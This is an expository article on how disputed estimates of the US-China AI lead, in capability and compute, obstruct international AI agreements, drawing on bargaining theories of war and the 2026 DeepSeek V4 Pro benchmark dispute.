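# Disputed estimates of the AI lead as an obstacle to international agreement

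## What an AI lead is and why agreements need an estimate of it

An AI lead is the distance by which one country's or company's artificial intelligence is ahead of another's. The term is used mostly in arguments about the United States and China, and in 2026 reports published days apart gave conflicting accounts of the American lead. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The article was about Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that had beaten two of the best American models in a coding test. Eleven weeks earlier, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. Six days after the Axios story, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published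 their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which rated Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at cyberattack tasks.

The test results behind these claims can all be correct, since they concern two different Chinese models and several kinds of task. But the ambiguity is a problem for governments that want to limit AI together, because many of the limits they might agree on depend on an estimate of who is ahead and by how much. That September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's expected visit to Washington, ABC News published an Associated Press report on the closing gap, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the report.

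### Capability, computing power and future position

People use the word "lead" for three quantities: how capable each side's models are, how much computing power each side has, and where each side can expect to stand some years from now.

Most headlines about an AI lead mean a lead in capability. They usually compare frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Some of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; the rest are available only through their developer's service, or not at all. Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and state the gap in points or in months. To get months, they find the older leading model that scores about the same and count back to its release. CAISI's figure of eight months is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI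 had released about eight months earlier. For the trailing side, this gap is called a lag. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its figure leaves out whatever either side keeps in-house.

A lead in capability does not convert to months at a fixed rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, distinguishes the capability gap, which is the distance between two AI models on a scale, from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Progress accelerates in Gan's model, so a leader at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three to cover the second. A gap of half the scale can therefore correspond to a lag of about 15 months or about three, depending on where on the scale it falls. Two negotiators could agree on the test scores and still disagree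 about the lead in months.

Companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. A compute stock is the total AI computing power that a country or company can use on a given date. Because chips differ greatly in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The conversion uses the chips' rated performance, which ignores memory, networking and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform somewhat worse in practice than their ratings.

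The remaining sense, expected future position, is a forecast, so present measurements can't settle it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and sets out two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States and its allies keep their present advantage. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it writes about, so it has an interest in the answer. Epoch AI reaches a compatible view of the hardware by modelling supply. It estimates that if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China makes for it in 2028, the share would be only about 11%. Chip forecasts are little help in judging whether a small supply of chips would mean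 weaker models in 2028.

In the month of the Axios story, which country was ahead depended on the meaning of "lead". Kimi K3 ranked first among models for front-end coding (building what a website's visitor sees), so China was ahead on that measure of capability. But China was far behind in computing power. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI compute that has entered use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

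RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) uses a comparison to factories to explain how China could match American models while remaining unable to run AI across its economy on the American scale. A manufacturer with one factory can build a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it cannot build as many or try out as many designs. Similarly, training one frontier model takes only a fraction of a large country's compute. The commentary puts the American compute advantage at roughly ten to one, though its own chart gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of between six and seven to one. RAND concludes that Washington should worry less about parity between models and more about total compute. Someone who expects one very capable model to be decisive would worry more about parity between models.

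### Which agreements need a baseline

A government that believes its AI lead is large and durable has less reason to start negotiating an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead.

Once the parties negotiate, much depends on whether the proposed terms need a baseline. A baseline is a set of figures for each side's starting position, from which the parties measure the limit.

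The need for an estimate of the lead is clearest in agreements that fix a ratio between countries. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the capital-ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at 5:5:3, and the negotiators could count battleships. If the United States and China now agreed to freeze their present proportions of AI compute, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch AI's figures. But *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of the two countries, cites a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, which gives China about 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. On those figures, the same freeze would leave China with about a quarter more compute than the United States. The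 two sets of figures may well cover different hardware and different periods. A treaty would have to define which hardware counts, and each government would know in advance which definition favoured it.

Agreements to cut from current levels also depend on an estimate of those levels. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, originally required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main ones from 1986 levels. If an AI agreement required countries to halve their computing power, a country with ten million H100-equivalents would have to give up five million. But if it persuaded the others that it started with fourteen million, it could keep seven million and give up only three million.

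Countries can write an equal ceiling on AI training without settling who is ahead, but they need some idea of where each stands to judge its effect. A ceiling above the follower's position and below the leader's restrains only the leader. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes an equal ceiling for the United States and China, with other states to follow. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. This limit is low enough to restrain both countries, since the paper puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times the limit. The paper still lists the loss of the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks.

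Their ceiling also requires a fairly complete count of the two countries' hardware, although the agreement does not need a ranking of the countries. To make sure that nobody trains a large model in secret, the draft prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so the parties would have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would use supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them.

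A slowdown limited to the size of the lead depends most on an accurate estimate of it. The leader, alone or by arrangement with others, offers to slow down only as far as it can without the follower passing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the true lag is two months, roughly what DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied for its V4 Pro model, the United States could pause for only about a third of that time.

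Even an agreed lag does not give the length of the pause. What the leader needs to know is the catch-up time, how long the follower would take to reach a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model the follower's capability $F_B$ grows each month by

$$\text{own research} + \delta\,(F - F_B),$$

where $F$ is the leader's capability and the last term stands for diffusion, meaning whatever the follower learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month, about a tenth in Gan's calibration, so it fades as the follower draws near. A follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress this way needs 12 months to draw level with a halted leader. Give the same follower the leader's compute, and it needs 4.4.

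Gan took the 12-month figure from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The fitted model then implies the 4.4 figure. Neither figure describes the actual United States and China. The comparison is still useful because it connects the meanings of "lead" by showing that the time a capability lead provides depends on how much compute each side has. This also means that a baseline goes out of date. If both sides pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the capability gap stays the same, but after two years Gan's follower could close it in 5.7 months.

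Other terms need no baseline. Two governments can open a hotline for AI incidents without agreeing on whose models are better, since the line works the same way whoever is ahead. A ban on a specified act doesn't need a baseline either, because a party has to know only whether the act occurs. The 1963 treaty that prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water did not require the United States and the Soviet Union to compare their arsenals, and a promise never to let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch would not require a comparison of models. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since one could also describe the $10^{24}$ limit as a ban on a specified act, and a ban can disadvantage the leader more than the follower.

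### Disputed estimates and unverifiable ones

Verification is how one party checks another's declarations or compliance. An agreement can need verification without needing a baseline, as with the test ban, where each side wanted to be able to detect the other's explosions. When an agreement does rest on a baseline, the parties have to check the starting figures as well as later conduct. Two problems with these figures are easily confused. An estimate is disputed when the sides give different numbers, and unverifiable when neither side can check the other's number.

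The evidence in the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro was largely open to inspection. The model is open-weight, and CAISI ran it on rented servers and reproduced one of the scores that DeepSeek had reported. The estimates of two months and eight months differed mainly because they used different benchmarks. However, some of CAISI's tests are private, so DeepSeek cannot rerun them.

An estimate can also be impossible to check even when nobody disputes it. If a government declares what it says is a complete list of its AI data centres and its rival has no other figure, there is no dispute, but the rival can't be sure the list is accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says such a declaration could mislead because the government might use declared clusters of chips for undeclared work, or might have clusters that it never declared. Smuggled chips make estimates hard to check even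 without a declaration. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, so even one organisation's upper estimate is more than five times its lower one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese companies' holdings. It also leaves out computing power that these companies rent abroad, which a treaty would have to explicitly include in or exclude from its definition of a compute stock.

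How hard a figure is to check depends partly on what a side must reveal to prove it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between declaring who owns compute and declaring what they use it for. A list of data centres is of limited direct use to a competitor, but a full account of how a company uses them would include its model weights and algorithms, which are its most valuable assets. A baseline measured in chips is therefore easier to ask for than one measured in capability, at least when the capability baseline has to cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

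The remedy depends on whether both sides can check the disputed figure. If both can, agreeing on a common test or counting rule can settle the dispute without on-site inspections. If neither can check the other's figure, a common rule only defines what they would count if they had access.

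## How disagreement about relative strength prevents a bargain

The theory that links disputed strength to failed negotiations comes from the study of war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both governments expect to win, each holds out for what it thinks it could take by force, and the two demands add up to more than there is to divide. Peace comes when they roughly agree on who is stronger. According to Kirkus Reviews (1973), Blainey described war as "a dispute about measurements" and found that a clear preponderance of power is more likely to prevent war than a balance. If the same holds for AI, an agreement should be easier to reach when one side has a wide, undisputed lead than when the lead is narrow and each side estimates it differently, although a leader that far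 ahead may see no need to negotiate.

Blainey did not explain why two optimistic governments fail to find terms that both would prefer to a costly war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out a simple bargaining model that shows what such an explanation must include.

### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 1. In an AI agreement the prize might be the total computing power the parties permit, and A's share of it is $x$. If they fail to agree, they enter a contest for the whole prize, which A wins with probability $p$. The contest does damage $c_A$ to A and $c_B$ to B, measured in the same units as the prize, so a side that cares little about the prize has a high $c$ even if the contest would do it little harm.

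From a contest A expects $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 - c_A$, or $p - c_A$, and it will accept any share at least that large. B expects $1 - p - c_B$. Since B keeps $1 - x$ in a deal, it will accept as long as $x$ is no more than $p + c_B$. The bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no agreement, is therefore

$$p - c_A \le x \le p + c_B.$$

The range of deals that both sides prefer to a contest has width $c_A + c_B$, the sum of their costs, so such a deal exists whenever the contest has a cost. If A has an even chance of winning and each side's costs are 0.1, both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance is 0.9, the range is 0.8 to 1. A large difference in strength therefore changes the terms of the deal but does not prevent one.

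The range can disappear when the sides disagree about $p$. Let $a$ be A's estimate of its own chance and $b$ be B's estimate of A's chance. A now wants at least $a - c_A$, and B will concede at most $b + c_B$. No deal is possible when

$$a - b > c_A + c_B.$$

Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and each side's costs are 0.1. A wants at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6, so there is no deal. If each side's costs are 0.2, A will accept 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.7. Their estimates are the same as before, but any share between 0.6 and 0.7 now suits both.

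The condition also depends on the direction of the disagreement. If A puts its chance at 0.5 and B puts A's chance at 0.8, the difference is again 0.3, but each side thinks it is weaker than its rival believes. With costs of 0.1 each, A would accept as little as 0.4 and B would concede as much as 0.9. An American government that fears it has lost its lead and a Chinese government that fears it is far behind could disagree widely about the gap and be more willing to settle as a result.

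Fearon considers three sources of conflicting estimates. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric, which is close to Blainey's explanation that they are swayed by "moods which cannot be grounded in fact." Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may have private information about its own strength or resolve that the other lacks. Under a strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain the disagreement, because two perfectly rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probability.

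An unreleased AI model is private information. But the dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly about which benchmarks to use, so sharing private information would do little to settle it.

### Why the sides do not share what they know

If private information is what prevents a bargain, both sides could gain by sharing it. They would reach a common estimate of their relative strength, see that a bargaining range exists and avoid the contest. Fearon argues that they don't share it because each side also wants a good share of what is in dispute, and can often get a better one by misstating its strength.

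Suppose B can announce how strong it is before A makes a demand, and faces no penalty for exaggerating. If A demanded less from a B that claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim. A knows this, so it makes the demand it would have made without the announcement, and the chance of a contest doesn't change.

Fearon finds this pattern in statements about willingness to fight in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Russian warning was sincere, but Russia could have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

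A side can also gain by hiding its strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at about even if it attacked immediately. If the Russians put their chance at 0.9, the two estimates of Russia's chance were 0.4 apart, and a deal would have been possible only if the two sides' combined losses from war equaled at least 40 percent of the value of the prize. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade.

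Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But Japan could not convince Russia by announcing that its army was good, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have been more persuasive, but would also have made the plan less likely to work.

A signal is informative when it requires a sacrifice that a weaker side would be unwilling to make. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. However, a mobilisation that proves a state's resolve also makes war more likely.

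An AI developer could prove a model's capability by publishing its weights, which a developer without such a model could not do. But the developer would then be giving the model to its rivals, who still would not know whether it had kept a better one.

Whether a government overstates or understates its AI capabilities may depend on what it is negotiating about. A government that is behind has reason to look close to the leader if it wants a large share of the computing power an agreement would permit. The same government may prefer to look far behind when it is trying to prevent tighter export controls. A rival that hears both claims can't safely rely on either to estimate the lead.

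### Offers that gamble on weakness

Talks can also fail even when some deal would be acceptable to both sides. Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* uses a model in which one side knows how strong it is and the other has to guess. Talks can fail in this model because the side that is guessing may make an offer that only a weak opponent would accept, when its opponent is in fact strong.

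Suppose a contest would cost the two sides 0.2 in total, and that after costs a strong B would get 0.5 from it and a weak B would get 0.2. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, the contest follows. A can offer 0.5, which B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 0.5. Or A can offer 0.2, which a weak B accepts, and A keeps 0.8. A strong B refuses 0.2, and the contest leaves 0.8 after costs, of which B gets 0.5 and A gets 0.3.

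Let $q$ be the probability that A gives to B's being strong. The low offer is better for A when

$$0.8(1-q) + 0.3q > 0.5,$$

which holds when $q$ is below 0.6. In general the threshold is the difference between a strong and a weak B's chance of winning, divided by that difference plus the joint cost. Here it is $0.3/(0.3+0.2)$. If the contest cost A a further 0.4, the threshold would fall to one third, and A would gamble only if it were fairly confident that B was weak.

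At $q = 0.5$, A expects 0.55 from the low offer and 0.5 from the safe one. It therefore makes the low offer, which gives the talks an even chance of failing, although it knows that B would certainly accept the safe one.

A bargaining range can still exist in this case. Consider an example in which each side's costs are 0.1, and A would beat a strong B with probability 0.4 and a weak B with probability 0.7. A doesn't know which it faces, so at $q = 0.5$ it puts its chance of winning at 0.55. A strong B knows the true figure is 0.4. The estimates differ by 0.15, less than the joint cost of 0.2, so a deal is possible. A would accept anything above 0.45, and B would concede up to 0.5. But A gives up this deal for a chance at 0.8, the most a weak B would concede. A disagreement too small to rule out a deal can still prevent one if the side making the offer thinks a hard line will probably work.

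Even full agreement about strength does not guarantee a deal. Fearon shows that A may take the same gamble when the two sides agree on $p$ and A is unsure only about B's costs. This corrects Blainey, who thought disagreement about relative strength was the usual cause of war. In AI talks, the corresponding uncertainty is how much the other government fears an unrestrained race. A negotiator who thinks the other side is frightened will ask for more, regardless of the test scores.

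The gamble also makes it hard to identify the cause of a single failure. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example with $q = 0.5$, A has the same beliefs and makes the same offer whether the talks succeed or fail, and the outcome depends on which type of B it faces.

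More information can make talks more likely to fail. Suppose A initially thinks B is strong with probability 0.7. It makes the safe offer and the talks succeed. Now A receives an imperfect intelligence report, which is equally likely to raise its estimate to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. If the report lowers the estimate, A makes the low offer, and half the time B is strong and refuses. The report has therefore raised the chance of failure from zero to one in four. A would still want it, because it increases A's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.525. A report that revealed B's strength with certainty would bring the risk back to zero, since A would then offer B exactly what it could get from a contest, whether B was strong or weak.

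A leaked benchmark score is more like an imperfect report of a rival's strength than a complete one. A government that sees it may conclude that its rival is probably weak and take a harder line, even though the score doesn't show that the rival will give way.

B has little reason to remove A's doubt about its strength. A strong B gets 0.5 if A makes the generous offer and 0.5 if the talks fail. If B could prove its strength without giving anything up, A would offer it the same 0.5. But if A learned from the proof how to prepare, and this cut what B would get from a contest to 0.4, A would offer only 0.4, and B would be worse off for having proved its strength.

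The result is this stark because only A makes an offer. Together, A and B save 0.2 by avoiding a contest. If B could bargain for half of that, it would break even after the same loss, and it would gain if the proof weakened it less.

The more a party would lose by proving its strength, the less likely it is to agree to inspection. To show how strong an unreleased model is, a developer may have to let outsiders test it, but outsiders who can question the model at length can also use its answers to train their own models. The leading developer may therefore be least willing to share the strongest evidence of its lead.

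### Whether rational rivals can both be optimistic

Slantchev and Tarar were answering Fey and Ramsay, who argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that optimism on both sides cannot lead two rational governments to war, because each should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence about its own chances.

In one example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody pays anything. Considering only their own rolls, each would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline with that roll. Bob reasons in the same way, so both will play only with a 5 or a 6. Now a 5 can at best tie, so both should decline with a 5 as well. If they play only with sixes, they will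 always tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

Fey and Ramsay prove the general result by averaging over all the situations in which war occurs. If both sides choose war, each must expect at least as much from fighting, after costs, as from a settlement. The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares in a settlement. Adding the sides' requirements together gives

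$$1 \ge 1 + \text{the costs of war},$$

which is impossible if war costs anything.

Their proof requires that both sides start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. It also requires that war occur only if both sides choose it, so either can always get the negotiated settlement by refusing to fight.

Slantchev and Tarar reject this last assumption. They give an example without any uncertainty, in which each side has an even chance of winning and loses the equivalent of a quarter of the prize by fighting, so each expects a net quarter of the prize from war. If the settlement on offer gives one side four fifths and the other one fifth, the side with one fifth would rather fight. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules it cannot, because its opponent chooses to negotiate and the settlement takes effect. The two sides avoid war in this example only because one can impose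 a peace that the other finds worse than war.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated that others would appeal to models like the one with the strong and weak B. Once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong, and A would rather offer 0.5 than fight. Only the rules of the model prevent A from making this second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that talks without a deadline remove the reason to concede. If A is content with the status quo and can always keep talking, it never has to make an acceptable offer, and it learns nothing from B's refusals. They also show that A's optimism can survive a refusal. If A doesn't know whether B is weak, middling or strong, it may follow the rejection of its lowest offer with a middling one, which a strong B will also refuse.

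Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, examine models in which either side can start a war, and conclude that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Slantchev and Tarar find that war occurs in their own model exactly when there is mutual optimism, but they call A optimistic whenever it is confident enough to make the low offer. A meets that definition at $q = 0.5$ in the example above, but it fails the stricter test, which requires that the two estimates rule out every deal. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether "mutual optimism" includes cases where both sides' beliefs make a gamble tempting but still allow a deal.

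Slantchev and Tarar have the better case on the substance, at least for international bargaining, where a government can refuse terms it likes less than the alternative. But the reasoning in the dice game is still useful. If a government is confident of its AI lead and its rival calmly turns down an offer based on that lead, the government should consider whether the rival knows something it doesn't.

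Governments probably don't often reason like this. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in an international crisis lowered their estimate of their own military chances because the other side stood firm, though they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. He takes this as a sign that disagreement about strength may come more from the difficulty of judging a complicated situation than from secrets.

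Fey and Ramsay's result assumes that both sides share the same prior beliefs. They find that it holds even if leaders ignore unwelcome news in certain ways, but that it can fail if the sides start with different beliefs for reasons other than different information. Views about AI often differ in this way. One analyst starts out convinced that computing power decides the future, another that the best available model does, and both can read the same test results without moving closer to agreement.

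### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Negotiations can also fail when the parties agree on the facts. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, there is a deal that both sides prefer to a contest, but at least one side will later have a reason to break the deal, and nobody can force that side to comply.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period, and each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. A would win a contest today with probability 0.4 and, as both sides know, with probability 0.8 from the next period on. A contest reduces each side's total payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize permanently.

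If B fights now, it expects $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$. If it waits, fighting will be worth only $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$, or 0.1 per period, and A will then concede no more than that. Even if A gave B the entire prize in the first period, B's total would be only $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so B prefers to fight now. Both would do better with a permanent deal that gave B 0.55 in every period. B would get 5.5 instead of 5, and A would get 4.5 instead of the 3 it expects if they fight now. The deal fails because A would demand new terms as soon as it was stronger.

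In general, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are A's chances now and later and $\delta$ is the weight on the next period, B attacks if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

B already knows the present balance, so measuring it better would not help. B fights because it agrees with A about how the balance will change. Fearon thinks they might avoid war if the rising side can hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, for example, a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains.

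Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that scholars have focused too much on information. If private information caused wars, the two sides should learn about each other by fighting and then settle, but many civil wars go on for years after both sides have understood each other's strength. He also argues that the standard account misreads the 1930s, when learning more about the opponent made war more likely. Britain kept making concessions for most of the decade, while it was very unsure of Hitler's aims. It went to war after it had become more confident about what he wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much.

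Powell traces several forms of the commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. He also counts disputes over a prize that cannot be divided as commitment problems. AI may seem like such a prize to anyone who expects the first very advanced system to give its owner everything. Even when the prize cannot be divided, Powell argues, both sides would prefer some arrangements to fighting, but neither can commit itself to them. Fearon mentions one such arrangement, a lottery that Mafia families used to share out construction contracts. Powell thinks information is essential to any account of the 1930s, but he argues that the sides may still have good reason to fight once the uncertainty is resolved.

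The two explanations call for different remedies in AI negotiations. If the United States and China disagree about how far China is behind, a common test might help. But suppose they agree that China is six months behind and are discussing a six-month pause. The United States may refuse because it expects to face an equal when the pause ends, with no assurance that China will then accept further limits. China may reject a permanent freeze because it expects to be stronger in a few years and sees no reason to lock in its share now. To meet either objection, the parties would need terms they would still want to keep after the balance changed.

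### When the alternative is a longer race

The same arithmetic applies to contests other than war. Fearon notes that economists have explained costly lawsuits in much the same way. If AI talks fail, both sides will usually keep developing AI, at least at first. In the model, $p$ is then a side's chance of coming out ahead, and the costs are whatever each side would save by stopping or slowing down.

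The costs of racing may be small, or even negative. War destroys things, but AI companies earn money from the models they build while racing, and governments want the medicines and weapons that might follow. Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, B would lose 0.1 by racing, and A would gain 0.15 from the race itself, whoever won. A wants at least 0.65 of the prize, and B will concede at most 0.6. They can't reach a deal even though they agree about who is ahead, because a bargaining range is guaranteed only if the contest is wasteful overall. Better measurement of the lead may therefore do little to persuade a side that sees little danger in AI.

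By contrast, a shared belief that the race is dangerous makes a deal easier to reach. In the earlier case, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.1, so no deal is possible. Suppose both also believe that the race has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a disaster that leaves neither with anything. A now expects $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.62$ from racing. B expects $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.35$, so it will concede up to 0.65. That makes a deal possible, even though the two sides disagree about the lead as much as before. Both have to believe in the danger, however. If A thinks there is none, it still wants 0.7, which is more than B will concede. Governments that cannot settle who is ahead could try to agree about the risk instead, but they may find it no easier to measure.

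A race can also happen without both sides' consent. Fey and Ramsay's result depends on each side being able to prevent the contest by choosing to negotiate, but a government that stops developing AI does not stop its rival, which may overtake it. In this respect, a race resembles the models that Slantchev and Tarar defend, in which each side must prefer the agreement to what it could get by refusing.

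A refusal is less final in an AI race than in bargaining models where a rejected offer leads straight to war. In those models, the side making the offer has to weigh a low offer carefully. In a race, it can make a low offer and return with a better one six months after a rejection. Only those months are lost, so hard bargaining is less risky and a first refusal is more likely. The delay may still be serious if a model trained in the meantime changes the balance for good. A side has little reason to improve its offer if it expects to gain from delay, and may take more drastic action if it expects to lose. Powell describes a related problem in ordinary arms competition, where a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate the threat.

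Racing also gives each side information about the other. Fey and Ramsay describe an older theory of how wars end, in which countries fight until their estimates of the outcome converge and then settle. In AI, each side can test the models the other releases, so a series of releases might make their estimates of the lead converge without any agreement to share secrets. But by the time both governments accept an estimate, it may be out of date, and each may have new models that the other has not seen.

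## DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026: two months behind or eight

In late April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro and published a technical report on it. On 1 May, CAISI published the evaluation that put the model eight months behind. The two-month estimate is also CAISI's, based on the scores that DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months.

### What DeepSeek reported

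DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compared V4 Pro with three American models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 Pro had the best score on three of the 22 tests, all in competitive programming or mathematics. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 tests with scores for both models and lower on the other 13, several of them narrowly. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, V4 Pro solved 80.6% and Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%.

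DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that its development therefore "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months." V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but not the models that replaced them, and DeepSeek probably based the range on V4 Pro's position between those two generations.

Readers inferred different lags from the same report. McGuire (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, noted that the models DeepSeek treated as V4 Pro's equals were about half a year old, and described this as broadly consistent with existing estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* accepted that the model led the Chinese open models but said the distance to the American models "feels further" than the range DeepSeek gave.

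The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* pointed out that companies seldom announce that a new product is behind. This makes DeepSeek's admission more believable than a claim of parity would have been. It isn't conclusive, since a Chinese developer may also prefer not to alarm the officials who control American chip exports.

### How CAISI rated the models

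CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult hacking challenges. For software engineering CAISI used SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond cover the natural sciences, ARC-AGI-2 covers abstract reasoning, and three competitions cover mathematics. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests, meaning that the public cannot see the questions. CAISI built PortBench, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. Only SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond also appear in DeepSeek's table.

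To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. A simple average treats an easy question and a hard one alike. The item response model instead estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the whole record of who solved what. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

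$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. Its odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds is $e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, whatever the subject.

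CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds. It rated V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, at 1260. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 mean that V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of

$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5.$$

Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, which makes its odds of solving a given task about 3 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time. The same gap in ability between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro produces a difference of 43 percentage points on the first task and only nine on the second, so a test on which most frontier models get almost everything right can't show much of a gap.

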